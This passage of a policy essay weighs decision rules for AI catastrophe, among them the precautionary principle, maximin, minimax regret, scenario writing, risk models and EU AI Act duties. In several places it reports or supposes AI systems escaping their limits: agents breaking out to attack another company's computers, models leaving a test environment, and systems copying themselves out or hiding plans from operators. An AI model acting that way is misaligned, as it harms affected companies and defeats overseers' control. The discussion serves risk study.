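Under guidelines the European Commission adopted in February 2000, precautions should be proportionate to the level of protection a government has chosen and open to review as new data arrive. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) gives three conditions for acting on the European principle: the harm is scientifically uncertain, it would be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing carries a greater risk than proportionate measures would. The last condition is demanding because a government has to compare two risks when it may be unable to estimate either. Regular review suits AI because a rule written for this year's models may be out of date by next year, but review is useful only while mistakes can still be corrected.

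In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin proposed a stronger version. They held that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. They also asked for an open, democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

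This burden need only require developers to show safety to some agreed standard. Beck described it as full proof of harmlessness, a reading that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a common misconception. One proposal divides the burden, so that opponents must offer some evidence that serious harm is possible and the developer must supply information about the product. If a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to look for dangers, but an AI company that needed test results to get permission would have a reason to run the tests.

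### Hans Jonas and the bad prognosis

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought that the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict, so older ethics, made for actions with nearby consequences, no longer suffice. He argued that when forecasts conflict, people should "give ear to those that warn catastrophe" (quoted in Bertrand, 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*), a rule he called the heuristics of fear. Jonas never used the term "precautionary principle", but Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reports that scholars generally credit him with its theoretical foundation.

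Jonas would have wanted governments to give Hubinger's 10% estimate priority over the sceptics' 0.12%. One objection is that people who always discount reassuring evidence will end up with false beliefs. His defenders can reply that regulators can act on assumptions that scientists don't hold. Toxicologists usually set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that appears acceptable in animals by 100. They do this to leave a safety margin, not because they believe humans are 100 times more sensitive. A government could likewise plan for a pessimistic forecast without endorsing it.

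Fear also has political risks. Jonas considered whether stopping an ecological crisis might require tyranny or a "noble lie" to the public. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to make people change willingly before someone forces them to. But Jonas gives no advice for cases where two prophecies of doom conflict, as when one expert warns that building an AI system will end in disaster and another warns that letting a reckless rival build it will.

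### When to plan for the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave precaution a more exact form in 2006. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the probabilities would take B, the maximin choice, but many would take A if they knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million.

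Maximin is therefore a poor rule for everyday life. Gardiner adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls to mark out the cases where it makes sense:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

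Advanced AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, since informed people who argued for eight weeks still gave estimates that differed more than a hundredfold. This falls short of total ignorance, though, because hardly anybody puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a trillion.

The condition that we care little for the gains is much harder to meet. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *‘We simply do not know’* that eliminating the worst AI scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. How much we lose depends heavily on how long the precaution lasts, because a permanent ban gives up a new medicine that a one-year delay would only postpone. Even one year matters to somebody who will die without the medicine, so saying that we care little for the gains is partly a claim about whose gains count. Some defenders of maximin instead take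 the condition to mean that certain losses are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction is the best candidate for such a loss, but people who accept small risks of it for the sake of progress evidently disagree.

Extinction is also clearly unacceptable. But maximin is attractive only if the minimum it guarantees is acceptable, and a government that waits has no such guarantee if a careless rival may build the system anyway. Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions therefore depends largely on what other developers would do, which his shooting example leaves out.

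Tokson (2024), a law professor, is more confident. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, he calls AI a prime case for maximin and answers Narayanan and Kapoor well by pointing out that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities. He also defends the experts' estimates, arguing that forecasters can estimate each part of an extinction scenario from precedents, such as the harm done by invasive species, and multiply the results. But the more reliable those estimates are, the weaker the case for maximin, which ignores them.

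Past uses of maximin are also a reason to be wary of it. Gardiner thought it suited decisions about genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. *‘We simply do not know’* describes both examples as badly out of date. Sunstein imagines a society that spends heavily to remove one potentially catastrophic hazard after another, each of unknown probability, until it has nothing left for dangers that are terrible but not catastrophic, and 90% likely.

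### Building or waiting

A rival rule, minimax regret, takes lost opportunities into account. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same circumstances. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes maximum regret as the greatest distance from the best choice. The rule is to choose the option whose maximum regret is smallest. People sometimes confuse the two rules, but according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the rules give the same answer only in special cases.

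Maximin and minimax regret recommend different choices in an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink there. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Scientists disagree about whether the iron would save the lake, the lake would recover by itself, or it will die regardless. The worst outcome is −17 if iron is added, since the lake could still die, and −12 if nothing is done, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Minimax regret recommends adding the iron, because doing nothing would turn out 7 worse than adding it if the iron would have worked, while adding it would never turn out more than 5 worse than doing nothing. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case.

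The next table applies both rules to a company's choice between building an AI system now and postponing it. The values are invented, and −1,000 stands for a catastrophe.

| | The system is benign | The system is dangerous | A careless rival is close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 100 | −1,000 | −100 |
| **Wait** | 60 | −50 | −1,000 |

If the system is benign, waiting gives up some of its benefits. If it is dangerous, building it causes the catastrophe, while waiting brings some loss but leaves time to discover the problem. If a careless rival is close behind, building now leads to a damaging race, but waiting lets the rival cause the catastrophe.

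Maximin gives no answer, because both options have a worst outcome of −1,000. The regrets are:

| | Benign | Dangerous | Rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 0 | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| **Wait** | 40 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Minimax regret favours waiting, but by too thin a margin to rely on. If the loss from waiting in the dangerous case were 150 instead of 50, the largest regret of building would fall to 850 and the rule would favour building. Nobody can measure the losses from an unbuilt system that precisely. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, which takes less information, but ranking them here means deciding whether a catastrophe caused by the company would be better or worse than one caused by its rival.

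Another approach is to treat the three columns as equally likely. Waiting then averages −330 and building about −333. But suppose there are two careless rivals, each with its own column of the same values. With four equally likely columns, building averages −275 and waiting about −498, so the way we draw the table reverses the advice. *‘We simply do not know’* rejects the assumption of equal probabilities as arbitrary. Maximin and minimax regret at least avoid this problem, since copying a column changes neither an option's worst outcome nor its largest regret.

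If we remove the rival, both rules favour waiting. Its worst outcome is −50, against −1,000 for building, and its largest regret is 40, against 950. If we keep the rival and remove the dangerous column, both rules favour building just as clearly. Someone who presents only one of these shorter tables has therefore settled the decision by choosing which column to leave out.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

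Sunstein (2003) makes essentially this objection to strong versions of the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both, along with "everything in between". In the full table, a rule against any option that might end in −1,000 forbids both building and waiting. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and neglect others. For instance, they feel losses more than missed gains and worry more about new technologies than about nature. On this account, a campaigner for a pause may have overlooked the rival's column. The objection applies equally to a company that cites its rivals as a reason to hurry and forgets that its own system may be dangerous.

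Defenders reply that most versions of the principle respond only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. With asbestos, for example, only one of the choices risked catastrophe. This is a good general defence, but it doesn't cover our table, where we set the two worst outcomes equal. Whether real AI policy resembles the table depends on facts about how close the rivals are and how careless they would be.

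The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more useful reply, because he builds Sunstein's objection into the rule. He says a usable version of the principle specifies a harm, how much people must know about it, and a precaution. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* lists postponing, banning or further studying a technology as possible precautions. The three parts must be proportionate to one another, which for Steel requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not also recommend against its own precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes that test. Steel also insists that uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction, so nobody may demand so much evidence that the rule never applies.

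To use his method, we first choose a harm to avoid, such as any outcome as bad as −1,000. We then look for the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. If imagining the catastrophe is enough, the rule forbids both building and waiting. Suppose we instead require evidence from tests or observed behaviour. If tests show that similar systems deceive their operators, and inspectors find no rival within two years of building one, the rule recommends waiting. If tests show no such deception, but inspectors do find such a rival, it recommends building. If there is good evidence of both dangers, raising the standard doesn't help, and we have to look for another precaution.

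A third option can often resolve the deadlock. Suppose the company could build a weaker system under outside supervision, with values of 80 if it is benign, −400 if it is dangerous and −300 if a rival is close behind. Its worst outcome is −400 and its largest regret is 350, so both rules rank it above building now and waiting. An agreement that made rivals slower or more careful would also help. If it raised the worst result of waiting from −1,000 to −600, both rules would rank waiting above building now. Wingspread's requirement to examine every alternative therefore matters more than it first appears, though the third option is useful only if somebody can build such a system.

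In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein himself concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn would be imprudent. He names AI among his examples and adds that if we take too many precautions, "well, so be it". His condition for maximin is that one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and that choosing the safer option doesn't sacrifice a great deal. The table meets that condition only if the rival is left out. *There is no core to precaution* goes further than Sunstein and denies that any single rule, Gardiner's included, can capture what careful people do.

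### Using a range of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret, as applied so far, ignore probabilities, but few people know nothing about how likely the outcomes are. Someone may be unable to say whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 12% but still be sure that it is neither one in a billion nor 90%. Imprecise probabilities represent this state of mind with a set of probabilities, often a range, instead of a single one.

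A range may be enough to settle a decision. Leave out the rival again, and let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous. Building is then worth 100 − 1,100*p* on average, and waiting is worth 60 − 110*p*. Waiting is better if

p > 40 ÷ 990 ≈ 4%.

The company should wait if the whole range lies above 4% and build if it all lies below, and in either case nobody has to agree on a single probability. If the range is 2% to 12%, it contains the threshold, so the company needs a further rule. That range is roughly the spread of the forecasts for mass death by 2100, but it is only an illustration here because those forecasts concern AI in general, not one system.

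A pessimist judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range. At 12%, building is worth −32 and waiting 46.8, so the pessimist waits. Someone who minimises regret considers both ends of the range. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) illustrates this with a doctor who can either monitor a patient or aggressively treat an illness the patient may have. To minimise regret, the doctor should treat if the midpoint of the range is above the probability at which both options are equally good. For the AI system, the midpoint is 7% and that threshold is 4%, so the company should wait. With a range of 1% to 5%, the pessimist would still wait, because 5% is above the threshold, but the regret rule would favour building, because the midpoint is only 3%.

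These rules give whoever sets the range a lot of power. If the company added Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% to the range of 2% to 12%, the midpoint would jump from 7% to about 51%. One extreme forecaster would then outweigh all the moderate ones. An average of a large group's estimates would move much less. Anyone who uses a range therefore has to justify its ends, which are often the least supported estimates.

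*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who assume unfavourable probabilities because they lack precise ones from people who give bad outcomes more weight. Someone in the second group might refuse to bet their house on a coin toss, even at good odds, while knowing that the chance is exactly 50%. A government could likewise refuse to accept a 1% chance of extinction even if everyone agreed on that figure. Better forecasts would change the first kind of precaution but need not change the second.

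### Possibilities missing from the list

A range of probabilities still covers only outcomes that somebody has listed. In a model of American monetary policy that begins in 1960, the economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent gave a starting probability of 1% to each of two theories of inflation that nobody had developed by then. In a November 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski argue that in 1959 those theories belonged to a residual category, labeled *r*, meaning "none of the above". They work out when this category justifies precaution.

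The people making the choice give each listed possibility *s* a weight μ(*s*) between 0 and 1, according to how fully it belongs on the list. A theory with strong support might get 1 and a doubtful one 0.2. Unlike probabilities, the weights needn't add up to 1, so people can raise the weight of one possibility without lowering the others. The residual category, which covers anything unlisted, gets its own weight, μ(*r*). Nobody knows how well each option would turn out in circumstances nobody has imagined, but people may be willing to set a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *H* on how much better waiting would be than building if something unlisted happened.

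Suppose building looks better on the listed possibilities. If we compare weighted totals, precaution is justified when

μ(r) × L ≥ Σ μ(s) × [w(build, s) − w(wait, s)],

where *w* is the value of an option and Σ adds up the results for all listed possibilities. In words, the weight on the unknown, multiplied by the least that waiting would gain there, must at least equal the whole known advantage of building. With minimax regret, and assuming that *L* is not negative, the condition is

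μ(r) × H ≥ max μ(s) × [w(build, s) − w(wait, s)],

where "max" picks the largest result among the listed possibilities. The most that waiting could gain from a surprise, after weighting, must at least equal the most it could lose in any listed case.

For example, a company might list two possibilities, each with a weight of 1. In one, the system works well and building is better by 40. In the other, it disappoints and waiting is better by 10. Building is therefore better by 30 in total. The company also believes that waiting will be better by between 100 and 1,000 if something unlisted happens. If it compares totals, it should wait when μ(*r*) is at least 0.3 and build when μ(*r*) is at most 0.03. Between those values the method gives no definite answer. Minimax regret favours waiting from 0.04 upwards, because 0.04 × 1,000 equals the 40 that waiting could lose.

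The result formalizes an old intuition. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only known risks makes the less familiar option look too good. The paper applies this to climate policy, among other cases, because warming may exceed the forecasts of every existing model. Slow cuts in emissions would then turn out worse than fast ones.

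These results depend, however, on surprises being worse for the company that builds. If waiting could also go wrong in ways that nobody has imagined, *L* is negative. If an unlisted event could favour either option by up to 1,000, the comparison of totals never recommends waiting, whatever the weight on the unknown. Under minimax regret, the two options tie once that weight reaches 0.04. Sunstein's objection therefore applies again, and a better list of dangers cannot answer it. An advocate of precaution needs some reason to think that building an unfamiliar AI system would bring more bad surprises than waiting. The speed and novelty of the technology, which Wynne treats as signs of ignorance, are a plausible reason, but they are hard to turn into values for *L* and *H*.

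The weights are also more like probabilities than they seem. Dominitz and Manski note that when the weights have a finite total, dividing each by that total turns the first method into an expected-value calculation. In the example, a company that waits because of the weight of 0.3 acts as if the unlisted possibilities had a probability of about 13% (0.3 out of 2.3). The regret version doesn't reduce to expected value. In either version, the weight on the unknown is a personal judgement, and Dominitz and Manski have not yet tested whether real decision-makers can supply one. They gave up on a weighted form of maximin because it can let a possibility with zero weight determine the choice.

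### How plausible is plausible enough?

Every version of precaution needs a way to exclude fanciful threats. Hopster, who defends a version for climate policy, finds that scholars agree a threat must be a realistic possibility, even though they disagree about almost everything else. But "realistic" is hard to define without naming a probability.

The philosopher David Resnik distinguishes plausible threats from probable ones. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, a threat is plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it. It might fit what we already know, resemble something that has happened, or have a precise and simple explanation. People could therefore call a threat plausible and still think it almost impossible. Loss of control over AI meets these criteria fairly well. AI agents have already broken out of their limits to attack another company's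 computers, and detailed accounts, such as Carlsmith's, describe how larger failures could follow. The threat from a careless rival also meets them well, since several companies are racing to build similar systems. An AI that destroys humanity by accident while cooling the planet for its computers meets them poorly, because nothing like it has happened and few of its steps have any support.

A test of this kind still admits too many risks. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a rule that people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if a "scientifically plausible mechanism" could make it lead to a catastrophe. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, so there is a plausible mechanism by which research rockets could start a nuclear war. Yet hardly anyone wants to phase them out. The obvious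 explanation is that people think such a war very unlikely and know of cheap ways to reduce the risk further, such as better warnings before a launch. If so, they are basing their decision partly on likelihood, which the rule doesn't mention.

A threshold rule still requires a judgement about probability, but a less precise one than p(doom). A government only has to judge whether a threat is above or below a line, which it can often do without choosing between 3% and 30%. But the judgement is hard for threats close to the line. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, raises this problem for proposals to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch would take precautions when it would be "irresponsible to ignore" the chance of suffering. McClelland replies that nobody can apply this rule with confidence if the margin of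 error covers both sides of the line. The same problem arises for AI catastrophe. If the line is 1%, the sceptics' median of 0.12% falls below it and the worried group's 20% above it, so the two groups would still disagree about whether the threat is realistic.

One remedy is to use several lines. The economist Alan Randall proposes that the evidence people demand should depend on how serious the threat is and how drastic the remedy would be. The two-column table gives the same advice. Waiting costs 40 if the system is benign and gains 950 if it is dangerous, so it is worthwhile above about 4%. A precaution that cost only 4 and gained as much would be worthwhile above

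4 ÷ (4 + 950) ≈ 0.4%.

People who disagree about whether to stop building a system may therefore agree to keep records of its failures or let outsiders test it. At these values, someone who puts the chance of danger at 0.12% would reject even the less burdensome precaution but accept one with a burden of 1.

McClelland suggests replacing a question nobody can answer with one that researchers can study. To suffer, an AI system would need both consciousness and states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If researchers find that a system lacks such states, they can rule out suffering, even though they may never settle whether it is conscious. For catastrophe, they could similarly look for abilities that a takeover would require, such as copying itself to other computers or hiding its plans from its operators. A system that lacked a necessary ability would need fewer precautions,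 whatever probability people assigned to catastrophe. The researchers would have to be right about which abilities are necessary, and they would have to test each new system before it could hide them. Current AI laws take a cruder approach when they attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

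## Methods and rules that act before the probability is settled

Some laws impose duties based on how much computation was used to train a model, so they apply before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. These laws respond to what the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The dilemma is worst when the only options are a ban and doing nothing. It is milder for measures that cost little, can be reversed, or produce evidence.

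### Writing the disaster first

In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked large insurers to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers after a kind of attack that had never happened. In the scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and the wind carried the caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east.

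Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this routinely for AI. They are concerned with ignorance more than uncertainty, because nobody can give a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known to God alone. Analysts who rely on records work with observed disasters, and they tend to assume that the worst one so far is the worst possible. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb named this habit the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. Carpenter and colleagues want to move events out of God's category and into the imagined one, in repeated rounds:

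1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, what the AI system does and how the harm follows.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also watch for real disasters and adjust their estimates.
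4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

In one of their sample stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Each step suggests a way to stop the attack. For example, the AI company could watch for such requests, and a suspicious one could lead the police to check laboratories. The story is therefore useful even if the underwriters can't agree on how likely such an attack is.

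Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating. Let λ be the yearly frequency of an imagined disaster, ξ its average damage, and π the chance that the analyst happens to think of it anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

Suppose the underwriters expect a $40 billion disaster once in 200 years. The expected loss is $200 million a year, and an analyst with a 25% chance of noticing the danger misses $150 million of it on average.

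This result is weaker than it looks, because the formula compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate, not the true figure. If the disaster would happen only once in 2,000 years, the true figure is $20 million, and the analyst who usually overlooks the danger will on average be closer to it than the underwriters.

Their main protection against such exaggeration is to have different people write the scenarios and estimate their likelihood. A good writer can make almost anything seem likely, but an underwriter who didn't write the scenario is freer to say that it will almost never happen. The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers were mainly asked to estimate their losses, not the chance of an attack. An insurer can work out the losses from a map and a list of its policies. For an AI catastrophe, underwriters would also have to estimate the frequency,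 with no more data than the forecasting panels had.

Adding detail to a scenario makes the damage easier to estimate but the exact event less likely. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour is close to zero, so the underwriters have to price a whole group of similar attacks. If two scenarios belong to the same group, adding their losses counts some of the danger twice.

Jasanoff's method had no rule for when to stop deliberating. Carpenter and colleagues propose holding another round if its expected benefit is greater than the cost of writing and pricing the story. But to use this rule, the agency has to guess the value of a story nobody has thought of yet. They also warn that people who have speculated at length may become overconfident about whatever they still haven't imagined.

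Publication has risks too, because terrorists can read the stories. An AI system with bad aims might also avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose others, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret. But outsiders then couldn't criticise those stories.

### Modelling one pathway at a time

Since the 1970s, engineers have estimated the risk of reactor accidents by breaking each accident into smaller failures and assigning a probability to each failure. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) ask what an equivalent for AI would look like. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts and compared two proposals. Their paper is mainly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and it covers only part of the risk that humans lose control of AI.

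Malcolm Murray of the non-profit SaferAI and his colleagues propose starting with specific scenarios. Modellers choose a representative attack and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They base the figures for a world without AI on past attacks. Experts then judge how much an AI model with a given score on a hacking test would change each figure, and a computer simulation turns their answers into a range for the yearly damage.

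Suppose 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises these figures to 150 groups, three attacks, 20% and $1.5 million, the damage becomes

150 × 3 × 0.2 × $1.5 million = $135 million.

None of the four figures has more than doubled, but the damage has risen almost sevenfold. The breakdown also shows that bringing the success rate back to 10% through better defences would halve the damage, even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

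The other proposal, which Jackson developed with a different group, uses a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. For example, the chance of a successful attack might depend on the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences. The network estimates the probability that a danger has crossed a chosen line, such as one that requires a company to pause a release. Modellers can update it when they get a new test result. But a standard network has no loops, so it can't directly represent attackers who change tactics after the defences improve. It can also require a very large number of estimates. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

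The scenario approach suits a government choosing between safeguards, and the network suits one deciding whether a limit has been passed. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models because different decisions require different ones.

Both approaches handle linked inputs poorly. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, but most risk models treat such abilities as independent. The same mistake can distort a chain of forecasts. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, and estimating the links may add more guesswork than it removes.

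A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody has chosen to include, so several participants thought that many current methods give a lower bound on the risk. A sound lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, if the modeled scenarios already exceed the limit, but it can't show that the system is safe. More speculation about unimagined disasters would improve coverage, but nobody has a test for when the list of scenarios is long enough.

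Without past catastrophes to compare it with, researchers cannot check a whole risk model, but they can test parts of it. For example, they can measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system and compare the result with what experts had assumed. The rest of the model would still rely on judgement.

Models that produce very different estimates of total damage can still be useful if they rank safeguards in the same order. One might estimate yearly damage at $50 million and another at $2 billion, while both show that faster security updates would help more than staff training. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on the ranking may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Such agreement is good evidence only if the models were built separately, since models that use the same experts and assumptions tend to agree even when they are wrong.

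*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six dangers, including sudden and gradual loss of control, from a hazard through an event to its consequences, without assigning numbers to the pathways. The maps show where people could intervene, but not which intervention to fund first. Loss of control has no historical cases to supply a baseline, so mapping its pathways without numbers may be as far as anyone can responsibly go at present.

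### Preparing to recover

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to rely on probabilities of extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as an important goal in itself.

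Their case rests on how slowly people have put earlier technologies to use. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give institutions time to adapt. They cite the 2010 stock market crash, in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. These work whatever caused the fall, so regulators don't have to predict the cause.

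Many measures of this kind are worth their cost whatever the estimate of AI risk. Suppose a backup control system for a city's water supply costs $10 million and would halve the damage from a $1 billion failure. It is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 2%. If storms and ordinary faults already put the chance at 3%, the city should buy the backup whether AI adds nothing or ten percentage points to that figure. People with different fears about AI will disagree only about how much more protection to buy.

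But people can't recover from extinction or from permanently losing control of their society. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about such outcomes because they reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems improve so suddenly that nobody has time to respond. Relying on resilience as the main defence therefore also depends on a forecast. They describe theirs as the median outcome and haven't tried to attach probabilities to it. The median is a poor guide to protection against disasters, since the typical house never burns down but its owner should still have a smoke alarm. Someone who sees a 5% chance of a sudden takeover could agree with them about the median and still want to prevent the takeover.

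They also expect the risks to come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, as the Chinese business news site Yicai reported. A slow rollout to customers doesn't protect against a system that does harm during testing. But people can repair and learn from a break-in, so the attack also supports their advice to invest in recovery.

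Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They may be right, but a government also has to ask how likely AI is to be ordinary and how bad the result would be if it isn't. It can adopt cheap resilience measures before answering those questions, but it needs the answers before deciding to rely on those measures alone.

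### Asking people how much danger they accept

A government that can't rule out an unrecoverable disaster has to decide how much danger is tolerable. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that too few people, with too similar values, have shaped the answer. They trace the study of existential risk to what they call the techno-utopian approach. Its supporters tend to believe that a world with more happy lives is better, that technology should take people beyond their present nature, and that the distant future often matters more than the present.

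These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it died in a nuclear war, but also if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange.

Cremer and Kemp offer limited evidence about what most people think. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey sampled the general public. The few studies that did found some overlap between the public's views and those of existential-risk researchers, though this depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Cremer and Kemp call for more of this research and accept that an unpopular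 view may be correct.

Their criticism also leaves much of the case for caution intact, because Gowers's figure of eight million expected lives doesn't include future generations. Values matter more when a danger comes with benefits, because someone with an incurable illness may accept a risk from faster AI research that a healthy parent would refuse.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of why extinction would be bad. They also want policies to be judged democratically, through deliberation as well as surveys. In a deliberation, people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they answer, so their answers should depend less on how a question is worded.

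A panel of citizens could decide what risk from AI is acceptable, but if it set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, nobody could show whether a planned system met it. The panel would do better to choose conditions that people can check. For example, it might say that a company must stop work on any system that copies itself to outside computers, and may resume only after independent testers have explained what happened. Specialists would then check whether anything the citizens had forbidden had occurred.

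Such a panel wouldn't need to agree on how likely catastrophe is, but it would still depend on specialists to say which events are warning signs. A panel in one country also couldn't bind a developer in another, and a government could ignore its advice.

### Legal duties in Europe

The European Union has put similar conditions into law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

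A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Signatories to the safety chapter (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) endorse the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each, they write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. They can give these estimates in words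 instead of numbers, such as "unlikely" for a harm's probability and "high" for its impact.

The company then defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case its tests have missed an ability or its safeguards fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

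The code borrows from both traditions. Companies have to estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and they may use surveys and combined forecasts. They also have to say in advance what would undermine their case for releasing a model, much as Jasanoff's question about learning would require. Public consultation is only one of several research methods they may choose.

After release, companies must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If a company involves no outside evaluator in its own tests, it must justify this to the EU's AI Office.

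The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm, and it runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

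Companies and regulators can follow these steps without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. But each company writes and defends its own criteria for what is "acceptable", so a company whose leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one whose leaders put it at 25% could both follow every step and reach opposite decisions about similar models. The code also calls for "state-of-the-art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

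Much therefore depends on the regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the EU had postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027. The EU can therefore enforce duties on loss of control, a danger with almost no track record, before it can enforce rules for some more familiar dangers.

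The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that, days before the new powers began, the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. They had assumed that the chapter would apply to between five and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

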